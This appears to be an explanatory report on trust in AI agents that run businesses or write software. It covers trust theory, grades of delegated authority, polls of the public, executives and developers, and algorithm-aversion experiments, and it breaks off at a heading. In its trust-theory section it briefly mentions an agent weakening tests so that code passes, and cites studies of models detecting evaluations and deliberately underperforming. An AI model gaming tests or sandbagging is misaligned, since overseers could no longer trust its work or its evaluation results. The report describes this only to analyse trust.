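# Trust in AI systems that run companies or build software, and what would justify it

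## Trust, trustworthiness and delegation

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act over many steps. It can send messages, spend money or change code, while a chatbot only answers questions. Companies have begun to give agents two jobs that people used to do. One is managing a business, which means setting prices, buying stock, hiring staff and choosing a strategy. The other is writing software and releasing it to the people who depend on it. Trust is central to debates about both jobs, but speakers often use the word for several things at once: what people feel about AI, how good the systems are, and how much people use them. Management researchers and engineers separated these ideas decades ago, and their distinctions apply to AI agents with some adjustment.

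### What trust is

The most widely used definition comes from the study of organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". A shop owner who leaves an employee alone with the till trusts the employee in this sense, and would have little need to if the owner watched every sale.

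Trust requires more than predictability or cooperation. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment and will keep bad news to themselves. A worker may also cooperate only because a powerful manager would punish anything else.

Mayer and colleagues wrote their definition with people in mind. It applies to a party that seems to act of its own will, so in their example a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. It is not obvious whether an AI agent is more like an employee or the weather. Lee and See took a middle position in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*. They argued that automation has no intentions of its own but reflects those of its designers, who built it for a purpose. They also argued that people respond to machines socially, and more so as the machines begin to talk. On this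 view, trust in an AI agent is partly trust in the company that trained it and in whoever wrote its instructions.

According to Mayer and colleagues, people judge each other's trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. Each quality has a counterpart in an AI agent, though the match is closer for ability than for benevolence or integrity.

Ability means skill within a particular domain. A firm may trust an analyst to prepare its figures but not to meet an important customer. Similarly, an AI agent's success at fixing software bugs is weak evidence that it can negotiate with a supplier, and an agent that handles refunds well may be poor at hiring.

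Benevolence is the belief that the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit in it. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who helps a protégé without being obliged to. An AI agent has no salary or career, so the usual reasons to doubt an employee's goodwill don't apply, but there are others. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat this as a form of the principal–agent problem, in which one party hands a task to another whose motives differ from its own. They think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that problems can come from training. Developers may give a system an incomplete objective, or the system may find a loophole that earns a high score without doing what the developers meant. An agent told to raise this month's profit could let the quality of the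 goods decline, and one told to make a program pass its tests could weaken the tests.

Integrity means following principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Consistency is not enough, because a party can be consistently selfish. For an agent, the practical test is whether it follows a rule, such as a spending limit or a ban on misleading customers, when the rule conflicts with its goal. Mayer and colleagues also count agreement between words and deeds as a sign of integrity. This applies directly to agents, whose reports of what they did can be checked against the logs.

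Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately, and a serious lack of any one can undermine trust. An outsider can judge ability from results, but can judge benevolence and integrity mainly when a party could have acted otherwise. Mayer and colleagues therefore warn that strong controls can keep trust from forming, because observers attribute good conduct to the controls. If an agent behaves well for six months while a person approves its every step, that is limited evidence of how it would behave without approval. This worry has some experimental support in the case of AI systems. Tomašev and colleagues cite studies in which advanced models, under controlled conditions, detected that researchers were evaluating them or deliberately underperformed on tests.

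Lee and See adapt the three grounds for trust to machines as performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it accordingly). They found that trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. A firm can count an AI agent's successes, but the inner workings of a large neural network are hard for anyone to inspect, and the firm knows about the agent's purpose mostly from the developer. Much of the trust in today's agents therefore rests on performance alone, and a conspicuous failure can remove it quickly.

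### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A system is trustworthy if it has the properties that would make it reasonable to accept being vulnerable to its actions, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the system's output or letting the system act.

People's use of a system does not always match their trust in it. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. A programmer with a deadline, on the other hand, may accept code from an agent that she does not trust at all. Mayer and colleagues explain part of this mismatch by the perceived risk of the particular act. In their model, a person goes ahead only if their trust is greater than that risk, so an owner with one fixed opinion of an agent can sensibly let it settle $20 complaints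 but not control the annual budget. They also count monitoring as evidence that a person is not taking the risk, which means that a programmer who uses an agent heavily but reads every line it writes hardly trusts it.

A survey of attitudes measures trust, and a usage log measures reliance. To measure trustworthiness, somebody has to examine the system or its work.

Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. According to Lee and See, over-trust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. Their examples are the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and pilots who left an autopilot in control as it crashed their Airbus A320. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse, as when operators in paper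 mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Both terms compare trust with capability, so someone who refuses to give an unreliable agent access to the company's bank account has low but well-calibrated trust.

A person's trust can match a system's average capability but still be wrong for particular tasks or times. Lee and See use "resolution" for how precisely trust reflects differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether trust varies by function and over time or applies only to the system as a whole. A manager has poor specificity if they trust an agent equally with a routine order and a lease negotiation, or if their trust stays the same after the developer replaces the underlying model.

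### Four grades of authority

Delegation means giving a system authority to decide or act within stated limits. Tomašev and colleagues stress that it is more than splitting up a task, because delegation also transfers authority and responsibility, and somebody must answer for the outcome. The limits can be exact, as in an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on identity systems for agents. An owner permits an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires.

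Engineers have long graded the authority delegated to machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and the levels of driving automation are a later example. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Four levels, based on when a person checks the work, are enough for the two jobs considered here.

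Suppose an online shop sells kitchen equipment. A customer asks for a $180 refund on a coffee machine 35 days after buying it, but the shop's policy allows refunds only within 30 days. That same week, the shop wants to change the code that applies discounts at checkout.

| Grade | The refund | The code change |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | The agent recommends an answer and drafts a reply. An employee decides and sends the money. | The agent suggests new lines of code. A programmer uses, alters or ignores them and releases the result. |
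| Acts after approval | The agent prepares the payment and the message, and both wait until an employee approves them. | The agent writes and tests the whole change, which goes live only when a programmer approves it. |
| Acts, with review afterwards | The agent pays at once. On Friday an employee reads through the week's refunds. | The agent releases the change at once. A programmer reads it the next morning and can reverse it. |
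| Acts alone | The agent pays. Nobody looks at the case unless the customer complains or the monthly total looks odd. | The agent releases the change. A person hears of a fault only from an automatic alarm or an angry customer. |

In the first two grades, a person has a chance to catch a mistake before it causes harm. This protection depends on how carefully the person checks. An employee who must approve two hundred refunds an hour will approve nearly all of them, and the shop's agent is then in effect acting alone. Tomašev and colleagues connect this with the managerial idea of span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can handle. They apply it to agents as the number that a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

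When review comes afterwards, the shop bears the loss from any mistake made before the review. A wrong refund would lose it $180, or a few times that if there are several. A faulty code change may leave a night of orders at the wrong price. When the agent acts alone, the damage is bounded only by limits the shop set beforehand, such as a daily cap on refunds. Trust in the sense of Mayer and colleagues begins in earnest at the third grade, where the shop accepts exposure to actions that nobody has checked.

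Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's grade of autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability, since developers can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action and let a less capable one run unattended on a narrow, simple task. A shop can also mix grades, for instance by letting the agent pay refunds under $50 and sending the rest to an employee.

### How the two jobs differ

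Errors in software often show within minutes. A program with a basic fault will not run, and automated tests, which compare what the program does with what it should do, soon catch many subtler faults. But some faults, especially security holes, stay hidden for years because nothing visibly breaks until somebody attacks. In management, the delays are longer and the causes are harder to separate. A misplaced decimal point in a price shows in that day's revenue, but a bad hire may take months to become apparent and a bad strategy may take years. By then, competitors and the economy have also changed, and nobody can tell how much of the loss the agent caused.

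Another advantage of software is that people can check it before it takes effect. A programmer can read a change and run it on a copy of the system while customers keep using the old version. Tomašev and colleagues call this property of a task its verifiability. They put mathematical proofs and formal code verification (proof that a program meets its specification) at the high end, where automatic checking can replace trust in whoever did the work. Open-ended research is at the low end, and needs either a highly trusted worker or expensive oversight. Most business software lies somewhere between, since tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Managerial tasks span the whole range. An employee can compare a refund with the written policy in a minute, but there is no such standard for a decision to enter a new market, and managers can't first try it on a copy of the company.

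Software development and management differ less clearly in how easily mistakes can be reversed. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code and can usually restore one quickly, while a manager cannot unsend a job offer or withdraw from a signed contract without consequences. But restoring old code does not recover data that the faulty version destroyed or make disclosed data private again. Tomašev and colleagues count deleting a database, a hazard of software work, among irreversible acts, along with sending an external email and executing a financial trade.

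A track record also depends on the number of comparable cases. Software teams make small changes all the time and record each one. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) draws on 300 million work events from 718 firms, including coding activity and meetings. A busy shop likewise settles thousands of refunds a year, but it may choose a new strategy only once in five years, under conditions that will not recur. One successful strategy is therefore very little evidence that the next will succeed.

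On all four features, software work is easier to delegate than running a company, at least when the work is routine. But each job includes both easier and harder tasks to delegate. A refund has more in common with a small code change than with a merger, and deleting customer records is closer to signing a lease than to correcting a spelling mistake on a web page. Mayer and colleagues made the general point in 1995, when they wrote that the question of whether you trust someone must be qualified by asking "trust them to do what?"

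### Where agents stood in late 2026

Agents had gone much further in software by then. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026. Both companies were reporting on themselves, and firms that sell AI are unlikely to be typical. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* notes that nobody has measured the share across the industry. A study in *Science*, which Fortune (2026) reported in January, gave a much lower outside estimate. It found that AI wrote about 29% of the functions from the United States in a sample of Python code on the public site GitHub.

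These percentages measure reliance but don't show which grade of authority the agents held. Google's figure covers code that its engineers approved, so it belongs in the second grade. Chen and Stratton found that when firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so checking became the bottleneck. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes a survey of organisations that use agents. The share that allowed some changes to be released without human review, or were preparing to allow it within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Agents that manage a whole business were still in small trials.

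## What surveys find among the public, executives and developers

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80% of American adults said they were unwilling to have a job in which an AI program supervised them directly and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15% were willing. Interviewers reached 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March 2026 by dialling random landline and mobile numbers, and the margin of error was 3.3 percentage points. Young adults were no more willing than older ones. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 82% of the youngest adults in the poll rejected an AI supervisor.

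Quinnipiac's question describes a supervisor that only assigns work and does not mention hiring, pay or dismissal, though some respondents may have imagined those powers too.

### How far the public would let AI decide

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers decisions with larger effects on people's lives. Fewer than one in ten US adults would let AI decide unsupervised whom to hire, who gets a loan or a college place, which prisoners to parole or which patients get a medical procedure first. Roughly half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) wanted AI kept out altogether. The survey covered 5,154 adults online from 5 July to 1 August 2026. It used a nonprobability sample, meaning that the organisers did not draw respondents at random from the population. They set quotas for age, race, region and similar traits, then weighted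 the answers to match national figures. Weighting cannot correct for everything that makes a person likely to answer online surveys. If such people are more at ease with technology than other adults, true acceptance is even lower.

Most Americans also have little trust in how companies use AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that, in a survey Gallup runs with Bentley University, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% in 2025. The share fell further among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, while the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

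People are more willing to let AI handle small personal tasks. EY, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets for *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026). In the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention. Ten percent had used an agent to buy products, and 11% had let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks. EY also asked whether, in various everyday situations, people would prefer AI to act by itself, assist them, or not be involved. Thirty-six percent wanted AI to redeem discounts by itself, but only 14% wanted it to handle financial investments by itself. For investments, 53% wanted AI to assist them and 33% wanted no AI.

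EY's respondents were imagining delegating to an AI system, and people who delegate can usually stop the system or switch to another. Quinnipiac's respondents were imagining an AI system with authority over them. A person can consistently want an agent that chases refunds for them and refuse one that sets their shifts.

Answers to general questions about AI vary much more between surveys than answers to questions about a particular role. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% answered harm and 34% good. Gallup asked about AI's effect on society and also let respondents say that it did equal amounts of harm and good. That option drew 52%, while 39% chose harm and 9% good. In April 2026 Just Capital, an American organisation that polls on corporate conduct, asked whether AI would be a net positive for society within five years. According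 to its *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), 70% of the public thought so, although the sample left out people who neither used AI nor had any interest in it. The share of Americans with a favourable view of AI's effects therefore ranged from 9% to 70% across these three 2026 surveys.

### "A say in" and "in charge of"

One poll seems to contradict the public's reluctance. Resume Now, which sells résumé-writing tools, surveyed 968 US workers on 18 June 2025 for its RoboBossing Report. Of these, 73% supported AI "having a say" in major company decisions such as hiring, layoffs and budgeting, and 66% believed that AI leadership would make the workplace fairer and more efficient. EMARKETER's *AI wins trust for budgets and hiring, not team morale* described this as a majority of US adults being "ready for AI to take their bosses'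 jobs".

The poll's other answers do not support that reading. When Resume Now asked the same workers whom they would rather report to, 62% chose a human manager and 34% an AI one. At least 39% of the sample must therefore have wanted AI to have a say without preferring it as a manager. Having a say can mean as little as forecasting next year's sales for the budget or sorting job applications into piles for a person to read. In both cases the AI system only advises, which is the lowest of the four grades of authority, whereas a manager decides.

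Rutgers' survey is a better test of the same distinction because it kept the decision fixed and varied only AI's role. For hiring, 34% of respondents would let AI assist without making the final call, but fewer than 10% would let it decide unsupervised. For parole, 26% would accept assistance. Support was well short of a majority even when AI only assisted, and most of that support disappeared when AI made the decision.

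Wording cannot explain every difference between the polls. Resume Now found that 34% *preferred* an AI manager, while Quinnipiac found that only 15% were *willing* to have one. Preferring an AI manager normally takes more enthusiasm than tolerating one, so Resume Now's figure should be lower. More likely, the two organisations reached different kinds of people. In Resume Now's sample, 94% said that their current job involved some form of AI monitoring. That share seems too high for a cross-section of American workers, since 44% of employed adults in Rutgers' survey a year later used AI for work at all. Quinnipiac's result deserves more weight because its sample was random.

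### Managers, executives and investors

Managers say they already use AI for decisions that much of the public would keep away from it. Fortune's *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire you* (2025) describes a poll by Resume Builder, a career website, in which about 60% of managers relied on AI for decisions about their direct reports. Of these managers, 66% used it in layoff decisions and 64% in firing decisions, which is nearly two in five of all managers polled in each case. Only about 32% of those using AI this way had formal training in doing so ethically.

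MyPerfectResume, another résumé company, polled 1,000 hiring managers. Workplace Journal's *AI now plays decisive role in hiring process, study finds* (2026) reports that 73% of employers used AI in hiring decisions. Resume Now's 73% is a separate figure that measured workers' opinions. More relevant to delegation, 65% of the hiring managers said that AI automatically rejected some applicants before any review. In those cases the AI is making decisions rather than giving advice, and an applicant it wrongly rejects may never find out. Both polls come from firms that sell help to job applicants and can gain from their worries about automated screening, so the exact percentages need caution. "Using AI" can also cover anything from an automatic filter to a manager asking a chatbot for a second opinion.

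Senior executives are far more optimistic about AI than the public. Just Capital has surveyed corporate leaders, institutional investors and analysts, and members of the public in three waves. Its samples were about 100 leaders and, in each of the two later waves, about 100 investors and analysts and 1,000 members of the public. The leaders in the latest wave came from organisations with at least 500 employees. The table shows the share of each group that expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years.

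| Group | Autumn 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate leaders | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| Investors | 80% | 94% | 76% |
| Public | 58% | 66% | 70% |

The apparent rise in public optimism may only reflect a change in who was surveyed. Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) cautions that the first wave covered all adults, while the second excluded people who did not use AI or care about it. The third wave had a similar filter, which about 80% of people passed. If 70% of those who passed were optimistic, they made up 56% of all adults, compared with 58% in the first wave, and any optimists among the excluded fifth would add to the 56%.

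The investors changed between waves too. The first group were members of a charitable foundation and people attending its event, while a market research firm recruited the later groups. The drop from 94% to 76% between January and April is therefore the more meaningful change. Just Capital's researchers link it to safety failures, disruption to jobs and rising costs, though they did not test that explanation. With only about 100 people in a group, chance alone can also shift a result considerably. Between the same two waves, the share of corporate leaders who expected large-scale job losses rose from 13% to 22%, which could easily be noise.

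Among corporate leaders, 98% expected AI to have a positive effect on their own firms, but their employees may not share this view. In April 2026, 84% of corporate leaders reported that AI had improved job satisfaction, while 43% of employed Americans who used AI said the same. Fewer leaders saw measurable gains in employee satisfaction, and their share fell from 37% in January to 25% in April. The share who saw measurable gains in customer satisfaction fell from 52% to 27% over the same period.

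None of these questions measures how much authority executives would give an AI system. A chief executive can expect large profits from AI and still want a person to approve everything it does. The closest evidence is the firm survey that Plumb described, which covers only the release of software changes.

### AI experts and the public

People who work on AI expect much more good from it than the public does. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, compares the two groups using surveys by the Pew Research Center. Pew questioned 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October of that year. It defined experts as people in the United States who had written or presented work at AI-related conferences in 2023 or 2024 and who said that their work related to AI. Among the experts, 73% thought AI would have a positive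 effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. For the economy the figures were 69% and 21%, and for medical care 84% and 44%.

The experts know more about the technology, but their careers also depend on it, and people who expected it to do harm may have chosen other work. The experts were less optimistic about some areas, with only 32% expecting a positive effect on criminal justice, 18% on the news and 11% on elections. Among the public, 9% expected a positive effect on elections. Of the experts, 39% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 64% of the public.

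The two groups also disagree about what AI will be able to do. Stanford HAI cites a forecasting project in which experts and members of the public predicted AI milestones. On questions about capability, public and expert predictions matched in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Part of the public's scepticism may therefore be doubt about AI's abilities, and better systems could remove that doubt.

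Pew's figures don't show that experts approve of AI managers, because Pew asked about effects on society over two decades. An expert can expect those effects to be good and still refuse to let today's agents run a payroll. The answers also date from 2024, before agents were common at work.

### Software developers

Developers use AI far more than the general public does, and they can often see for themselves when it is wrong. The largest regular survey of them comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Its 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June and drew more than 49,000 responses. In it, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. But ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI* reports that 46% did not trust the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% in 2024. Stack Overflow reported the results in *2025 Developer Survey Reveals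 Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025).

News reports give two figures for the share of developers who trusted AI's accuracy in 2025. Rowe (2025), in *Survey*, gives 33%, down from 43% in 2024, while others give 29%. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) shows that both figures come from Stack Overflow, with 29% in the company's written analysis and 33% in its detailed results on AI. In the detailed results, 3% "highly trust" AI's accuracy. If the 33% includes them, about 30% trust it somewhat, and the written analysis may have counted only that group. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Stack Overflow has not confirmed it.

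Stack Overflow changed the question in 2026. Its new survey ran from June to August, and the company published the results on 6 October. There were 30,903 responses from 169 countries, but only 14,304 people answered the question about trust. Instead of rating AI's accuracy, they chose the statement that best described how far they trusted its output at work. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives these results:

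| Statement | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the responses for the four statements that express some trust and reports that 87% of developers now trust AI, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 31% is a third figure for 2025, and the comparison is unsound anyway because the two years' questions differed. A developer who thinks AI is often wrong but uses it for throwaway scripts could have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and "low-risk work tasks only" in 2026 without any change of mind, so the results don't show whether trust rose.

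The 2026 answers are more useful on their own. The most common response was to trust AI if its work is easy to verify, which is hardly trust as Mayer and colleagues define it. Only one developer in fifteen would rely on AI for important decisions. The tasks developers give to AI fit this pattern. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), by a company that trains programmers, reports that about 75% of respondents rated AI useful for implementing software, where they can run the code to see whether it works, and 35% rated it useful for communication, which has no comparable test.

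Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample of developers, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey, as the research statistics site Our World in Data points out. *« C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs »* (2026) covers another survey, the State of Devs 2026, which recruited its respondents differently and found them more divided. It ran from July to September and had 5,463 respondents. About half of those who answered its question on AI were positive and about two-fifths negative, compared with 62% favourable and 22% unfavourable in Stack Overflow's survey.

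Sonar, which sells tools for checking code and so has a commercial interest in doubts about AI-written software, published a survey in January 2026 of more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work within the past year. *AIコーディングが日常化* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that 96% did not fully trust that AI-generated code was functionally correct. A careful programmer would not fully trust a colleague's code either, so the more troubling result is that only 48% always checked AI output before committing it, that is, saving it into the project's shared history. The survey also found that 58% used AI on services critical to their organisation, so its use was not limited to prototypes.

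Developers have since handed over more of their work. JetBrains, which makes programming tools and sells AI features in them, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地* (2026) reports that 90% used coding agents at work every week and 68% every day. JetBrains' full report, published in November, drew on 28,945 responses. *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that more than half of the working developers who used agents had completed over 60% of their development tasks with an agent's help in the previous month. But 58% of developers said they needed more time to review what AI produced, and 42% said they needed more time to correct or rewrite it. Of those with one or two years of experience, 60% thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years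 or more. This may be because experienced developers notice more faults, or because they write better code themselves.

### The reasons people give

Respondents' doubts concern the quality of AI's work, the organisations that use it, and what happens to people when it succeeds.

| Concern | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% of US adults think they can trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever | Quinnipiac University Poll |
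| Accuracy | 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output in 2025 | ITPro |
| Security | About two-thirds of people in 23 markets worry that AI systems will be hacked or breached | EY |
| Accountability | About 60% of people in 23 markets worry that organisations will not hold themselves accountable when their use of AI has bad consequences | EY |
| Jobs in general | 79% of US adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years | Gallup |
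| Own job | 30% of employed US adults are concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Fairness | 23% of hiring managers doubt that AI is used fairly in layoffs | Workplace Journal |
| Moral judgement | 53% of US workers believe only humans can make tough or morally complex decisions | Resume Now |

Respondents weren't asked why they would reject an AI supervisor, so these shares don't rank the reasons. Quinnipiac asked about AI supervisors and jobs separately, and someone worried about unemployment may reject an AI supervisor for another reason.

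The concerns also call for different responses. Evidence that a system makes few mistakes would address doubts about accuracy, but it would not ease the fear of losing work and might increase it, since a more capable system can replace more people. An accurate system also does not resolve worries about whether companies are accountable. EY found that 55% of people worried that organisations would break their own AI policies or government rules.

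Opinion is divided on whether AI is fairer than people. Many see it as a remedy for human favouritism. In a Resume Now survey, 55% of workers believed that AI could make better promotion decisions than people, and 54% trusted it to give unbiased feedback. But Gallup found that Americans were about as likely in 2026 as in 2023 to say that AI was worse than people at giving hiring recommendations, while the share who said it was worse at driving fell by seven points and at giving financial advice by six.

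Quinnipiac also asked people to suppose that an AI tool was proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Even then, 81% wanted both AI and a human to read the scan, 14% wanted only the human and 3% only the AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took this as a sign that the public lacks trust in AI. His interpretation fits the 14% who would choose the less accurate reader alone. But the majority's answer is reasonable if people and machines make different mistakes, since each can then catch some of the other's. Involving a human also gives the patient someone to question and hold responsible.

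When asked what would raise their trust in AI, respondents tend to choose outside checks and openness. In EY's survey, 67% said they would trust AI more if an independent group had reviewed it for safety and fairness. In Rutgers' survey, 76% wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. Among developers, @IT (2026) reports that 78.7% of Stack Overflow's respondents called it important or very important for AI to cite its sources. Stack Overflow's own summary gives 93% because it also counts those who found it "somewhat important". All these answers are respondents' predictions about their own future attitudes, which experiments can test by changing one feature of a system and observing whether people rely on it more.

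### What surveys cannot show

How much people say they trust AI is a poor guide to whether they use it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Rutgers found that 72% had used a major AI tool and that 48% of daily users were worried about AI. Some of these people use AI where a mistake would do little harm, or check what it tells them. Others have no choice, since 31% of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said their job required it.

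Self-reported behaviour can also be unreliable. Developers who tell Sonar they always check AI's code may check less thoroughly than they remember, and people may disagree about what "acting on my behalf" means. In EY's survey, 9% of respondents said they had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi in the past six months, but some may have counted ordinary cars with driver assistance. Usage logs and code records avoid this problem, but they don't record what the user thought.

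It is just as hard to measure people's knowledge of AI by asking how much they know. In Quinnipiac's poll, 25% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI trusted its information most or almost all of the time, against 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. That first group was also more likely to be very concerned about AI, by 50% to 31%. When Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%. Daily users averaged 49%, though 82% of them said they understood the basics of AI. People who claim to know a lot about AI may only use it more, so the Quinnipiac results don't show that learning about AI increases both trust and concern.

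Opinions can also change for reasons unrelated to the systems. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, Rutgers found that this had reversed, to 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at 46%. Both groups had access to the same products, so product quality can hardly explain why their confidence moved in opposite directions.

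A poll also cannot establish whether scepticism is justified. If 80% of people say they would refuse to work for an AI supervisor, an employer learns that recruitment would be difficult, but not whether the supervisor would schedule shifts badly.

Finally, very few respondents have probably worked for an AI manager, so most were imagining one, perhaps based on a chatbot or an unhelpful customer-service line. Developers' answers are more informative because most developers have seen AI succeed and fail at their own work, and their trust varies with the task and how easily they can check the result. Warehouse staff whose shifts had been set by an AI program for a year could describe an AI supervisor in similar detail. They might rate it higher or lower than the public does, but none of these polls reports their answers separately.

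## Experiments on when people hand decisions to a machine

Polls cannot show why some people trust AI more than others. People who use it every day may trust it because it has worked for them, or may use it because they already trusted it. Experiments can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to different versions of a situation, so that the groups are otherwise alike on average. If the groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the feature the researchers varied caused the difference.

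Many experiments also pay participants for good decisions, so they measure reliance as well as stated trust. But the tasks are usually small and artificial. A participant choosing who makes a forecast may have a bonus of a few dollars at stake, far less than a company risks when it gives an AI agent its budget.

### After people see a machine make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people in a university laboratory to act as business school admissions officers. Participants read a few facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

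The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Before the forecasts that counted, one group saw how the model did on 15 applicants, another made its own forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more applicants. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

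The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among those who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Participants were more forgiving of themselves. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among those who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

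Dietvorst and colleagues called this reluctance algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs at least as well. They found it again in an online experiment in which 1,036 people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, yet those who had watched both a person and the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on the model than those who had not seen it perform.

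In another of the experiments, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and those who had seen the model's results were again less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own judgement is not the whole explanation. Participants seemed readier to pick the model over a stranger than over themselves, though this compares separate experiments. If the difference is real, resistance to an AI agent should be strongest among the people whose work it would take over.

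### The effect of a little control

Participants in the 2015 experiments tended to think algorithms were better than people at weighing information consistently, but worse at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. Someone with these beliefs might accept a model if they could step in when it seemed wrong. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested this by letting some participants change the model's forecasts. Everyone knew the model's average error beforehand. The table shows how many chose to use the model.

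| Task and sample | No changes allowed | Some changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 76% if they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles; 73% if they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts |
| Airline passengers by state, 1,040 people online | 47% | 75% if they could move each forecast by up to 5 ranks; 77% if they could overrule 10 of the 20 |
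| Students' test scores, 816 people online | 47% | 71% for changes of up to 10 percentiles, 71% for up to 5, and 68% for up to 2 |

In the last experiment, the amount of control made no detectable difference to people's willingness to use the model. People who could move a forecast by two percentiles were about as willing as people who could move it by ten, and on average they changed it by 1.33. In another experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and less likely to lose confidence in the model after it made mistakes.

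Letting people change the machine's forecasts usually improved results because more people then chose to use the machine, which forecast better than they did. The changes themselves helped less. In the airline task, people who could change ten forecasts by any amount did about as well as people who could change none, because many of their changes were large and wrong.

A company could use this finding to make staff more comfortable with an AI agent, for instance by letting them approve or slightly edit its decisions. But the model that forecast test scores was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and a two-percentile adjustment could correct very little of that. So if employees accept an agent after gaining some control over it, their acceptance is weak evidence that the control would stop a serious mistake.

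### When people prefer the machine

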